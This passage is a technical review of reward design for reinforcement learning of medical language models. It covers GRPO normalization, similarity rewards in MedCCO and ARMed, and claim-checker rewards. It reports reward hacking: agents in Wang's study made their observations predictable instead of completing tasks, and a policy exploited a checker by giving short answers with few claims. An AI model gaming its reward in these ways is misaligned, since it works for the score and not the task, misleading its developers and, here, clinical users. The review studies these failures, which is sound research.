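The same algebra gives the opposite result when the dominant parts of a reward don't vary. If every rollout for a question gets the same word-overlap score, all of the variance comes from the semantic part, however small its weight.

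Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, measured this effect in language-model agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulator. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a small reward for getting better at predicting its next observation. When all four attempts at a task failed, the small reward supplied most of the remaining variation. If $C$ is the reward that all attempts share, $s_i$ is the prediction score and $\lambda$ is now its coefficient, each reward is $C+\lambda s_i$, and

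$$A_i=\frac{\lambda\,(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma(s)}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma(s)}$$

The coefficient cancels out of the advantages. In three runs with coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, the advantages reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend. Values this large are possible because the training code compared up to 200 individual steps at once. When only four single answers are compared, no advantage can exceed about 1.7.

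All three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less because the agents learned to make their observations predictable instead of completing tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the spread, the success rate returned to its level in training without the prediction reward.

This is a single-author preprint about agents, which can easily exploit a prediction reward in a way that a model answering clinical questions cannot. The cancellation also does not occur if one of the four attempts succeeds, because the difference of 10 then far outweighs the small reward. But the arithmetic applies to any composite reward. If a True/False grader marks every rollout "False" and the developers have added a length bonus with a weight of 0.01, the advantages for that question depend only on length and are as large as ever, despite the small weight.

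### The case for dividing

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the strongest theoretical support for dividing by the spread. They argue that it gives each question a suitable step size. A training step can overshoot where the objective curves sharply, so a standard choice is to make the step inversely proportional to the curvature. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature near the current parameters is at most a constant times the spread. Questions with little spread therefore allow larger steps, which the division produces.

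The analysis also assumes that updates for different questions don't interfere with one another. The convergence bound with division equals the bound without division multiplied by a factor of 2.5 times the average spread. The bound with division is therefore better when the average spread is below 0.4, and the spread of 0/1 rewards can't exceed 0.5. During one run of a GRPO variant on a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor fell to 0.47. This factor compares the two guarantees, not measured speeds.

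In practice, the benefit depended on the questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with division was about 3 percentage points more accurate on easy problems and 7 points more accurate on hard ones after 300 steps than one trained without it. A 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems did equally well with and without division.

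These experiments provide little evidence about near-ties, because 0/1 rewards don't produce them. With eight rollouts, as in this study, a group of 0/1 rewards has a spread of either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by the spread enlarges any differences two- to threefold. For the four scores between 0.981 and 0.987, dividing by the spread enlarges the differences about 450-fold.

The curvature argument extends to narrow scores. Dividing all the scores by 100 also divides the gradient and the curvature by 100, so steps 100 times larger are safe. Safe here means only that the steps raise the score, which may not make the answers better. When a reliable check gives 0/1 rewards, low spread means the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With an insensitive learned scorer, the spread can be low even when the policy is right half of the time.

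### GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Two later methods treat the spread differently. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the spread. DAPO does both, but replaces groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong with groups sampled from other questions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for 0/1 rewards the update always points from the wrong rollouts towards the right ones. Its size is proportional to the spread with GRPO and to the square of the spread with Dr. GRPO.

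The table applies the three rules to continuous scores and gives the range of the advantages for four rollouts. This assumes that, with such scores, DAPO discards only groups whose scores are all equal.

| Method | Scores from 0.981 to 0.987 | Scores from 0 to 1 | Four equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.34 to 1.34 | −1.34 to 1.34 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.003 to 0.003 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |
| DAPO | −1.34 to 1.34 | −1.34 to 1.34 | group discarded |

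Only Dr. GRPO gives the near-tie little influence. This helps if the small gaps are mostly error, but if they reflect real differences in quality, it brings back the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe. DAPO's filter removes groups whose rollouts all get the same score, which is useful with a True/False grader because such groups are common. Bay and Yearick estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be entirely right or entirely wrong. Similarity scores rarely tie exactly, so with them the filter would remove almost nothing. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter filter that removes questions with low reward variance.

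The division also changes what training maximizes. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with 0/1 rewards, training without division maximizes the average of $p$, while GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p=0.05$ or $p=0.95$. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to progress on very hard and very easy questions. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective, or any other rescaling, to $p$ itself, although they find its practical effects hard to predict when there are many questions.

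The extra weight can help when the check is reliable. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. But the extra weight is a risk when the grader is unreliable. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the grader marks one of them "True" by mistake, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the spread-dependent size of this mistaken update is 66% of that for an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Such mistakes matter most on hard questions, where there may be no correct rollout to compete with them.

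A larger constant in the denominator is a compromise between the two methods. Davis and Recht show that GRPO's objective approaches $p$ as the constant grows. With a constant of 0.1, the largest advantage in the table's near-tie would fall from 1.34 to 0.03, while for the scores from 0 to 1 it would fall only to 1.06. But to choose the constant, developers need to know how large a gap between scores must be to reflect a difference in quality, and that varies from scorer to scorer.

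### What no rescaling can recover

All these methods compute advantages from the scores alone, so two rollouts in a group with the same score get the same advantage. Suppose three rollouts answer "left pneumothorax", "right pneumothorax" and "enlarged heart", and the scorer gives them 0.98, 0.98 and 0.80. GRPO's advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and Dr. GRPO's are +0.06, +0.06 and −0.12. Both methods give the answer with the wrong side the same advantage as the correct one. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.085, almost 40 times that of the near-tie in the table, so measuring reward variance would not reveal the problem.

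Rescaling doesn't correct a wrong order either. If a group contains only an answer with the wrong side, scored 0.981, and one with the correct side, scored 0.980, GRPO gives +1 to the wrong answer and −1 to the correct one. Sampling more copies of these answers doesn't help if their scores stay the same. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a check that compares the side named in the answer with the side in the reference.

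## Training runs that reward similarity to a reference answer

Models trained with similarity rewards usually improve on the tests that their developers report. These gains don't show whether insensitivity does harm, because the developers combine similarity with other rewards and often measure the gains with the same similarity scores. The two most informative cases are MedCCO and ARMed, which both answer questions about medical images.

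### MedCCO

Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained MedCCO from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images and text. Their training data came from three public datasets: VQA-RAD (radiology), SLAKE (X-ray, CT and MRI) and PathVQA (pathology). Together these contain 14,379 closed questions, which have a fixed set of possible answers such as yes and no, and 12,996 open ones. The policy first trained on the closed questions, with exact match as the reward. It then trained on the open questions with a mixture of word overlap and BERTScore:

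$$R_{\text{open}} = 0.35\,\text{BLEU-1} + 0.35\,\text{ROUGE-1} + 0.3\,\text{BERTScore}$$

The total reward is 0.8 times this score plus 0.2 for correct formatting, so word overlap has a weight of 0.56 and BERTScore a weight of 0.24.

The reference answers average about five tokens, which makes word overlap more useful than it would be on long answers. If a five-word answer has one wrong word, its overlap falls by 0.2 and its reward by 0.112. A drop of 0.05 in BERTScore would lower the reward by just 0.012. The reward therefore penalizes "right" in place of "left" mostly through word overlap, which penalizes a harmless synonym just as much.

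Rui and colleagues also found that many questions had more than one correct answer. The SLAKE question "How was the image taken?" has "CT" as its reference answer in one place and "axial" in another. A similarity reward would penalize a correct "CT" whenever the reference is "axial". They used a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite such questions to match the detail in the answers.

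After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's combined score for open questions rose from 32.2 to 40.0 on VQA-RAD, from 40.2 to 65.7 on SLAKE and from 17.2 to 29.6 on PathVQA. This score combines BLEU-1, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, the same three measures used in the reward, so a policy that had learned only the references' style would also raise its score.

Accuracy on closed questions is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on wording. Averaged over five datasets that the policy hadn't trained on, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.2%, compared with 49.0% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Most of this gain came from Quilt-VQA, where accuracy rose from 50.2% to 69.4%. The average gain on the other four datasets was 1.7 points. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.9 points on average, none of it from Quilt-VQA.

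It is unclear how much of this to credit to the similarity reward, because no run removed BERTScore from the reward. It is also unclear whether the ordinary GRPO model trained on the open questions. According to the paper's text it did, but the results table lists that model separately from joint training on open and closed questions. If ordinary GRPO used only closed questions, training on open questions with the mixed reward helped, or at least did no harm.

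Training on closed questions before open ones worked better than mixing them. Rui and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the rewards, in which exact match causes sharper updates than the continuous score. But GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards for each question, which removes most of that difference. Ties seem a more likely cause of any imbalance. Exact match often gives all ten rollouts for a question the same reward, which produces no update, while the continuous score almost always gives them different rewards. In mixed training, open questions would therefore produce an update at nearly every step, and closed questions much less often.

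### What ARMed measured

ARMed uses the composite reward described in the first section. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) presented the first version in *Breaking Reward Collapse*, which they later retitled. They criticize MedCCO for using absolute BERTScore values as a reward, which they say fails to separate good answers from bad.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for one pass through the same three datasets used for MedCCO. They tested it on those datasets and three others: VQA-Med, which has open questions, and PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA, which are multiple-choice.

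During training with unadjusted similarity scores, which the paper calls the static reward, BERTScore had a mean of 0.986 and a reported variance of 0.029. Cosine similarity had a mean of 0.903 and a reported variance of 0.045. The BERTScore variance is impossible, because scores between $m$ and 1 with mean $\mu$ can't have a variance above $(1-\mu)(\mu-m)$. With a mean of 0.986, that limit is 0.014 for scores between 0 and 1, and 0.028 even if scores could go down to −1. The reported figures are presumably standard deviations, which would still mean that most scores were near the top of the scale.

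BERTScores clustered near the top of the range don't by themselves prove insensitivity. An answer identical to the reference scores 1, so a high mean partly reflects correct answers. The figures also appear to pool answers to many questions, and the paper doesn't give the typical spread among rollouts for one question.

The compression is clearer in the test results. The model trained with the static reward had a BLEU-1 of 52.4 on PathVQA and only 20.0 on VQA-Med, but its BERTScores on the two datasets were 98.0 and 96.3. Some of the VQA-Med answers that share few words with the reference may be good paraphrases, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them are.

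Liu and colleagues also tracked the Normalized Contribution Index (NCI), the share of the advantage's variance that comes from each part of the reward. With the static reward, the format part's NCI quickly fell to almost zero, and the semantic part's NCI gradually fell to about 0.2. The shares add up to 1, so the remaining 0.8 or so must have come from word overlap.

They describe the fall to 0.2 as a clear sign of reward collapse, which seems too strong. Since overlap and similarity have equal weights, an NCI of 0.2 implies the similarity scores had between a quarter and half the spread of the overlap scores, assuming the two weren't negatively correlated. Similarity therefore had less influence than its weight suggests, but it still had some. How much of that influence was independent of word overlap depends on the correlation between them, which the NCI doesn't measure. The format part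 falls to zero when every rollout has the correct format, so its fall isn't a fault.

### The adaptive reward

To address this, ARMed stretches the similarity scores around a moving threshold, separately for BERTScore and cosine similarity, in the following steps.

1. The code discards scores below 80% of the current threshold and adds the rest to a history of up to 2,000 recent scores.
2. It takes the median of this history as a target.
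3. It moves the threshold $T$ towards the target by at most 0.01, and never above 0.995.
4. It measures how far each score $r$ lies from the threshold, relative to the distance between the threshold and a perfect score.
5. It passes the result through an S-shaped function that is steeper above the threshold than below it.

The last two steps are

$$\hat r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-T}{1-T},\,-1,\,1\right) \qquad r' = \begin{cases}\tfrac12\,(1+\tanh 5\hat r) & \text{if } \hat r \ge 0\\[2pt] \tfrac12\,(1+\tanh 2\hat r) & \text{if } \hat r < 0\end{cases}$$

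where clip replaces values below −1 with −1 and values above 1 with 1. The 80% cut-off, the median and the slopes of 5 and 2 are example settings from the paper. The table shows the effect with a threshold of 0.98.

| Original score | Adapted score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.975 | 0.27 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.985 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mapping widens a gap of 0.01 around the threshold, from 0.975 to 0.985, to about 0.65. Near the top of the scale, it almost removes a gap of the same size. Liu and colleagues intend this, because a correct answer in different words can't reach a score of 1, and the policy shouldn't lose much reward for the different wording. The mapping therefore reduces oversensitivity to wording while it addresses insensitivity to meaning.

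The mapping works less well at the bottom of the scale, where this threshold gives every score of 0.96 or lower the same 0.02. If all eight rollouts for a hard question score below 0.96 on both metrics and both thresholds are at 0.98, a near miss gets the same semantic reward as nonsense. The mapping then creates the kind of ties it was meant to break, and any partial credit has to come from word overlap.

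In training, adapted BERTScore had a mean of 0.648 and a spread of 0.104, and adapted cosine similarity had a mean of 0.514 and a spread of 0.112. If these spreads are also standard deviations, they were about 3.6 times as wide as before adaptation for BERTScore and 2.5 times as wide for cosine similarity. The NCIs of word overlap and the semantic part then settled at similar levels. The method therefore changes the scores as intended, but a wider spread helps only if the scores rank the answers correctly.

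Suppose a correct paraphrase has a word overlap of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.985, while a false answer has 0.8 and 0.975, using one similarity score for both metrics. The text and semantic parts are each weighted 0.4. Without adaptation, they add up to 0.47 for the paraphrase and 0.71 for the false answer. With adaptation, they add up to 0.45 and 0.43, so the correct answer scores higher despite its different wording. Rescaling one part of a composite reward can therefore change the order of the totals, though this example is the best case for ARMed.

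With the two similarity scores swapped, the paraphrase gets 0.975 and the false answer 0.985, and adaptation increases the false answer's lead from 0.24 to 0.50. This case is more worrying for clinical answers because BERTScore can score a negated answer above a paraphrase, as the earlier calculation showed. The mapping is an increasing function, so it can't correct BERTScore or cosine similarity when either ranks answers wrongly. It can change how their weighted sum ranks the answers when the two metrics disagree, but nothing in the method makes that change favor the correct answer.

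### Does the mapping leave the best policy unchanged?

Liu and colleagues defend the mapping by saying that it preserves the ranking of rewards and so adheres to the principle of policy invariance. They cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that a particular way of adding to a reward never changes which policy is best. The addition at each step is

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

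where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step, and $\gamma$ here is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, leaving only an amount that depends on the starting state. Every policy's total changes by that same amount, so the best one stays best.

For complete answers to a given question, the theorem would allow adding the same constant to every rollout's reward. It doesn't cover ARMed's method, which applies a curve that raises some rewards and lowers others by different amounts.

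The claim would hold if a policy could identify the top-scoring answer to every question and similarity were the only reward, because any strictly increasing curve would leave that answer on top. But real policies are uncertain, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order.

Suppose a policy detects a pneumothorax but can't determine which side it is on, so a guess is right half of the time. The vague answer "pneumothorax" scores 0.975 whichever side is correct. Naming a side scores 1.00 if the guess is right and 0.94 if it is wrong, an average of 0.97, so the vague answer earns slightly more under the original reward. After the mapping is applied with a threshold of 0.98, the vague answer scores 0.27, while naming a side scores 1.00 or 0.02, an average of 0.51. The mapping makes guessing the better strategy without reversing the order of any two scores.

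Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. A dataset of short factual answers rewards guessing, but a clinician would usually prefer to know that the model can't tell left from right.

The claim that the mapping leaves the best policy unchanged also fails for other reasons. The penalty for drifting from the reference model makes the size of a gap in reward matter even when there is no uncertainty. Because the threshold moves, the same answer to the same question can earn 0.92 at one point in training and 0.27 at another. And since similarity is only one part of the reward, changing its scale changes the trade-off with word overlap. Changing that trade-off is the purpose of the method, and if the mapping left the best policy unchanged, it could only make training faster.

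### The ablation

Liu and colleagues trained versions of the model with different rewards, starting once from the original model and once from a model first fine-tuned on extra knowledge data. They added the fine-tuning because they noticed that the policy tended to repeat types of answer that had earned high rewards before, even when these were factually wrong. This resembles the harm expected from an insensitive reward, but they give no figures for how often it happened. To counter it, they selected 4,581 varied training questions, covering both common and rare answers, and had an earlier version of ARMed write out the reasoning for the core set. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting examples before returning to reinforcement learning.

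The table compares the rewards on four of the six test sets. Word overlap is the average of BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1, and similarity is the average of BERTScore and cosine similarity, both over PathVQA and SLAKE. Multiple choice is the average accuracy on PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA. The last column is the paper's reported overall average.

| Reward | Knowledge data | Word overlap | Similarity | Multiple choice | Printed average |
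|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | no | 59.8 | 96.4 | 33.2 | 68.99 |
| Text and static semantic | no | 61.1 | 97.7 | 34.4 | 70.29 |
| Text and adaptive semantic | no | 63.1 | 97.2 | 34.1 | 70.49 |
| Text only | yes | 67.9 | 97.3 | 33.6 | 72.05 |
| Text and static semantic | yes | 67.7 | 97.7 | 34.5 | 72.34 |
| Text and adaptive semantic | yes | 70.3 | 98.0 | 35.5 | 73.72 |

The static semantic reward raised the printed average by 1.30 points without the knowledge data and 0.29 points with it, which doesn't fit the idea that a model learns nothing from an insensitive reward. Replacing the static reward with the adaptive one added another 0.20 points without the knowledge data and 1.38 with it. The printed averages differ slightly from the plain means of the ten columns behind them, which put the adaptive gain at 0.6 points without the data and 1.4 with it. Either way, the adaptive gain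 is small compared with the effect of the text reward, which alone raised the average from 46.07 to 68.99.

Much of that large rise is probably a change in style. The untrained model had a BLEU-1 of only 5.3 on PathVQA, as expected of a model that doesn't write short answers in the dataset's style. Training with the text reward raised this to 49.6. On PMC-VQA, where style matters much less, the same training raised accuracy only from 45.7% to 46.4%.

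Without the knowledge data, the adaptive reward gave lower semantic similarity than the static one, while word overlap rose by two points. Average cosine similarity fell on all four sets of open questions, including VQA-RAD and VQA-Med. This is surprising because the adaptive method increases the influence of similarity. One possible explanation is that the mapping gives so little credit below the threshold that the policy learns to attempt an exact answer rather than a close one, as in the pneumothorax example. More of its answers would then match the reference, but the rest would be further from it. The drop could also be ordinary variation between runs. With the knowledge data, similarity rose slightly, so the pattern isn't consistent.

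### How far the results support ARMed

The main weakness is that the evaluation largely repeats the reward. Eight of the ten columns behind the average are BLEU-1, ROUGE-1, BERTScore and cosine similarity, and BERTScore and cosine similarity are computed with the same two biomedical language models that scored the rollouts in training. If BERTScore gives a negated finding 0.95 in training, it gives it the same score in the test, so the evaluation can't detect the fault that ARMed is meant to fix. No clinicians rated the answers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics don't fully capture semantic correctness or clinical reasoning.

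Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it differs little between the two semantic rewards. Without the knowledge data, the model trained with the adaptive reward scored 0.80 points lower than the one trained with the static reward on PMC-VQA and 0.25 points higher on MedXpertQA. With the knowledge data, it scored 0.70 and 1.35 points higher. Each test has 2,000 questions, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point. The trained models in the table also scored between 19.9% and 22.3% on MedXpertQA, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

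Like MedCCO's developers, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite ambiguous questions before training, but they also reported results without this step. Those results are the strongest evidence for the adaptive reward. Without the rewriting, accuracy on PMC-VQA was 39.6% with the static reward and 46.7% with the adaptive reward. The seven-point difference is too large to attribute to the choice of test questions, and the adaptive reward also did better on four of the other five datasets.

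It is hard to tell what caused this difference. The static run ended below the untrained model's 45.7%, as did supervised fine-tuning (37.6%), which trains the model to reproduce the reference answers. Ambiguous questions evidently harmed training with the static reward but not with the adaptive one, for reasons that are unclear. After the questions were rewritten, the static run scored slightly higher than the adaptive run on PMC-VQA, at 48.1% against 47.3%. Rewriting the questions seems to have mattered more than spacing the scores better, since it raised the average of the four metrics on PathVQA by 6.1 points with the static reward and 7.5 with the adaptive one, several times the gain from changing the reward.

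On the rewritten questions, supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, had a higher average across the four metrics than the first version of ARMed for SLAKE, VQA-RAD and VQA-Med. That version had the adaptive reward but no knowledge data. It was ahead on PathVQA and both multiple-choice tests. Reinforcement learning therefore has no clear advantage over imitation in producing answers that resemble the reference.

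The static reward probably helped modestly, and adapting it may have helped a little more, perhaps mainly when the questions were ambiguous. The experiments don't test whether the trained model makes fewer errors such as naming the wrong side or missing a negation. To find out, radiologists could grade a few hundred answers from the static and adaptive models without knowing which model wrote each one.

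### Similarity multiplied by correctness

A similarity score can do less damage if a wrong answer can't benefit from it. Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, used this idea to train a model that rates a scan as "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate" for a patient's condition. The American College of Radiology publishes the correct ratings with written justifications, and another language model condensed those justifications into short factual statements.

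The reward first checks the rating. If it is wrong, the reward is zero, apart from a separate reward for format. If it is correct, the reward is the similarity between the model's reasoning and the experts':

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{rating correct}]\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{\text{expert}},\, e_j^{\text{model}}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of expert statements, and $e$ is the embedding of a sentence. The code finds the sentence in the model's reasoning that is most similar to each expert statement, then averages these similarities over all $N$ statements. This works like BERTScore's recall, with sentences in place of words.

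A correct rating always earns more than a wrong one as long as the similarities are positive, even when the cosines cluster between 0.8 and 0.9. Similarity affects only how correct answers compare with each other. When all six rollouts for a question are correct, all the variation in the reward comes from similarity, whereas a plain correctness reward would produce no update.

Tziakouri and Menolascina started from Llama 3.1 8B and used about 1,800 combinations of condition and procedure, 70% of them for training. They compared three models, all with access to summaries of the relevant medical literature. Macro F1 gives the three ratings equal weight, and training time is relative to a simpler model without the literature.

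| Reward | Macro F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rating | 45.6% | 1.2 |
| Correct rating multiplied by similarity | 51.6% | 1.3 |
| Correct rating, with separate grade for reasoning | 52.7% | 1.8 |

The similarity factor raised the score by 6 points, which is better evidence than ARMed's because the test counts correct ratings, not similar wording. The difference between the last two models was not statistically significant, which favors similarity on cost. But the grader was Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small and old model, so the result is only weak evidence of how similarity compares with a good grader.

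The gains were less consistent in four conditions the models hadn't trained on. With the literature the radiologists had cited, macro F1 was 40.5% for the correctness reward, 44.5% for the similarity reward and 46.6% for the grader. With literature from an automatic search, the similarity reward had the highest score, at 45.9%.

It is also unclear why the similarity factor helped. It may have taught the model to consider the right things, such as radiation risk, or simply produced updates on questions that the model already answered correctly. A run with a meaningless factor, such as a random number between 0.8 and 0.9, would have distinguished between these explanations.

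The reward remains insensitive to errors in the reasoning itself. "This scan exposes the patient to radiation" and its negation would probably have similar embeddings. Because the average runs only over the experts' statements, adding a false sentence does not lower the reward, and can raise it if the sentence resembles one of those statements more closely than the rest of the reasoning does. Tziakouri and Menolascina warn that their methods may overlook logical errors and clinical nuances.

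### A very small weight in RSIMed

Developers can also reward similarity but give it little weight. In *RSIMed*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 9 and 27 billion parameters to diagnose rare diseases from hospital records. A frozen copy of the model wrote some of the training questions from retrieved medical literature. They cite MedCCO as a precedent for rewarding similarity, but embedding similarity has a weight of only 0.05 in their reward. The other components are exact match (0.20), format (0.20) and a language model's judgements of the answer and the reasoning (0.55 in total).

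With these weights, a difference of 0.1 in similarity changes the reward by 0.005, while a difference of one point in the grader's mark for the diagnosis, on a scale from 1 to 5, changes it by 0.05. A fluent wrong diagnosis therefore can't earn a higher reward than a correct one through embedding similarity as long as the grader marks the correct one higher.

The small weight on similarity is less of a safeguard when all eight rollouts name wrong diagnoses and the grader gives them the same marks. Similarity alone then determines the advantages, and its weight cancels out, as with the length bonus in the previous section. Dai and colleagues design their questions so that the model gets about half of them right, partly because groups with equal rewards produce no update. This should make equally marked groups less common, but with a similarity term, those that remain rarely have exactly equal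 rewards. The policy then learns from whichever wrong answer is closest to the reference, which could be useful if closeness means a related disease and harmful if it means a similar name.

The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 2,452 test cases rose from 0.334 before any training to 0.516, with a language model judging whether each diagnosis matched the reference. This result is for the whole system, and Dai and colleagues did not tune its settings, so it is not evidence that the similarity term helps or that 0.05 is a good weight.

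The comparison runs suggest that the supply of questions mattered more than the reward. When Dai and colleagues trained the same model only on the labeled cases, accuracy peaked at 0.463 and then fell to 0.133. On a fixed set of generated questions, it peaked at 0.441 and fell to 0.359. The reward weights apparently stayed the same across these runs, so the reward that worked with a steady supply of new questions did not keep accuracy from falling without it.

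## Training runs that use checkers, graders and rubrics

A checker can catch a false claim that barely changes a similarity score, but only if its labels differ between good and bad answers. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, by Ji, Kwak and colleagues, describes a checker whose labels hardly differed. The policy trained with it improved anyway, so the harm from such labels is difficult to measure.

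### One system with four checkers

Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical questions with two tools. One tool searches 26 million passages from PubMed abstracts, textbooks and other medical sources. The other splits a draft answer into claims and checks each against the retrieved passages. They compared four checkers, keeping the policy, search tool and reward weights the same.

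| Checker | Splits the answer | Labels each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | by sentence | Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, by the probability it gives each label |
| Classifier | by sentence | PubMedBERT, fine-tuned on MedNLI |
| Hybrid | with GPT-4o-mini | Meditron-3-8B, as above |
| GPT | with GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |

The reward is

$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1+\phi) + P_{\text{format}} \qquad \phi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\,p_k$$

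Here $K$ is the number of claims, $p_k$ is the checker's confidence in its label for claim $k$, and $s_k$ is +1 for an entailed claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one. The format term subtracts 0.5 if the answer lacks the required tags and 0.3 if it is shorter than 50 characters. The base reward weights exact match at 58%, word-overlap F1 at 25% and length at 17%. Answers of 80 characters or more get full credit for length.

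The multiplication is meant to limit the reward for a wrong answer, as in the reward of Tziakouri and Menolascina. The safeguard is weaker here because the base reward hardly measures correctness. The policy's answers were 200 to 400 characters long and the references more than 500, so exact match was almost always zero. An answer with an F1 of 0.2, about the average after training, has a base reward of 0.217, of which 0.167 comes from its length.

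The checker can therefore change the reward a great deal. Suppose an answer with this base reward makes four claims, and the checker labels each with a confidence of 0.9. The reward is 0.41 if it labels all four entailed and 0.29 if it labels one of them contradicted. Raising the F1 from 0.2 to 0.3 would add only 0.025 to the base reward. But if the checker labels every claim neutral, the reward is 0.217 even when one of them should have been labeled contradicted.

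### Almost every claim neutral

The log-probability checker labelled 97% to 99% of claims neutral and almost none entailed. Ji and colleagues call this checker signal collapse and write that it reduces the gradient to zero, but it removes only the checker's contribution. The policy still learns from word overlap, length and format, and those updates stay at full size because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards.

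The classifier labelled 54% of claims entailed. The log-probability checker did not, so Ji and colleagues changed it one step at a time to find out why.

| Change, added to the previous ones | Claims labelled entailed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Evidence limit raised from 256 to 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini also labels the claims | 65.6–77.5% |

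The original limit had cut the retrieved passages to one or two sentences. With so little evidence, "neutral" must often have been the right label, so the short passages caused part of the collapse. Splitting sentences into separate claims made little difference. Replacing the scorer added another 28 to 40 points, which suggests that Meditron's probabilities favored "neutral". Some of that rise may have come from GPT-4o-mini's prompt, which penalized neutral labels.

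Ji and colleagues conclude that the fault is specific to log-probability scoring. The classifier needed none of the repairs, which supports this conclusion. But the log-probability checker also stopped giving every claim the same label once it had more evidence, and a checker that labels more claims as entailed is not necessarily more accurate. Without clinicians' labels for the same claims, it is impossible to tell which checker was most accurate.

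They also argue that accuracy on a standard test does not predict collapse. Their comparison is imperfect, because the 81.2% accuracy they cite for Meditron-3-8B is for a version trained further on the task, whereas the collapsed checker used raw probabilities. Even if accuracy does predict collapse, their advice to look at the labels a checker gives to the policy's own answers before using it as a reward still holds.

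### What the policy learned anyway

The table shows the results on 1,479 test questions. BERTScore compares the answers with references written by physicians.

| Checker used in training | BERTScore | Word-overlap F1 | Claims entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.538 | 0.191 | – |
| Log-probability (collapsed) | 0.599 | 0.197 | 80.1% |
| Classifier | 0.600 | 0.215 | 54.0% |
| Hybrid | 0.565 | 0.186 | 75.8% |
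| GPT | 0.591 | 0.184 | 86.1% |

The policy trained with the collapsed checker did practically as well on BERTScore as the best one. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the format the system enforced. It ran a check automatically after each search and answer, regardless of the labels, and 98.9% of the resulting answers had the required tags. A version that only searched used the tags in 58.6% of its answers and scored 0.537 on BERTScore, no better than the untrained model.

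The last column is hard to interpret. The 80.1% comes from GPT-4o-mini, because the collapsed checker's own figure was zero. The paper says GPT-4o-mini computed the other support rates too. If so, training with the classifier produced fewer supported claims than training with a checker that called everything neutral. But another table in the paper gives 80.1% for the classifier as well.

Each setting was run only once, and scores appear to vary widely between runs. When Ji and colleagues kept the checking step but removed the checker's part of the reward, BERTScore was 0.576. The run with the collapsed checker scored 0.599, even though its reward was nearly the same because the checker's multiplier was almost always 1. With the classifier at half its normal weight, BERTScore was 0.531, below the untrained model, and at double weight it was 0.545. It seems more likely that scores vary by several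 hundredths from run to run than that the ideal weight is so narrow. Variation of that size would be larger than the 0.009 gap between the classifier and GPT.

The classifier had no clearer advantage over the collapsed checker with two other policies. On Qwen3-4B, BERTScore was 0.591 with the classifier and 0.594 with the collapsed checker. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.521 and 0.597, respectively.

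BERTScore might also have failed to detect a benefit of the classifier, such as fewer reversed findings. On MIRAGE, a set of medical multiple-choice benchmarks, the policy trained with the classifier scored 58.3% and the one trained with GPT scored 52.1%. This comparison excludes the collapsed checker.

The study shows convincingly that a checker can give nearly constant labels during training, but not that this made the answers worse.

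### Short answers that satisfy the strongest checker

GPT-4o-mini's labels varied, but the policy learned to exploit them. Because $\phi$ is an average over the claims an answer makes, an answer with a single entailed claim scores as high as one with ten claims that are all entailed. The checker is therefore insensitive to omissions, and each additional claim adds a risk of contradiction.

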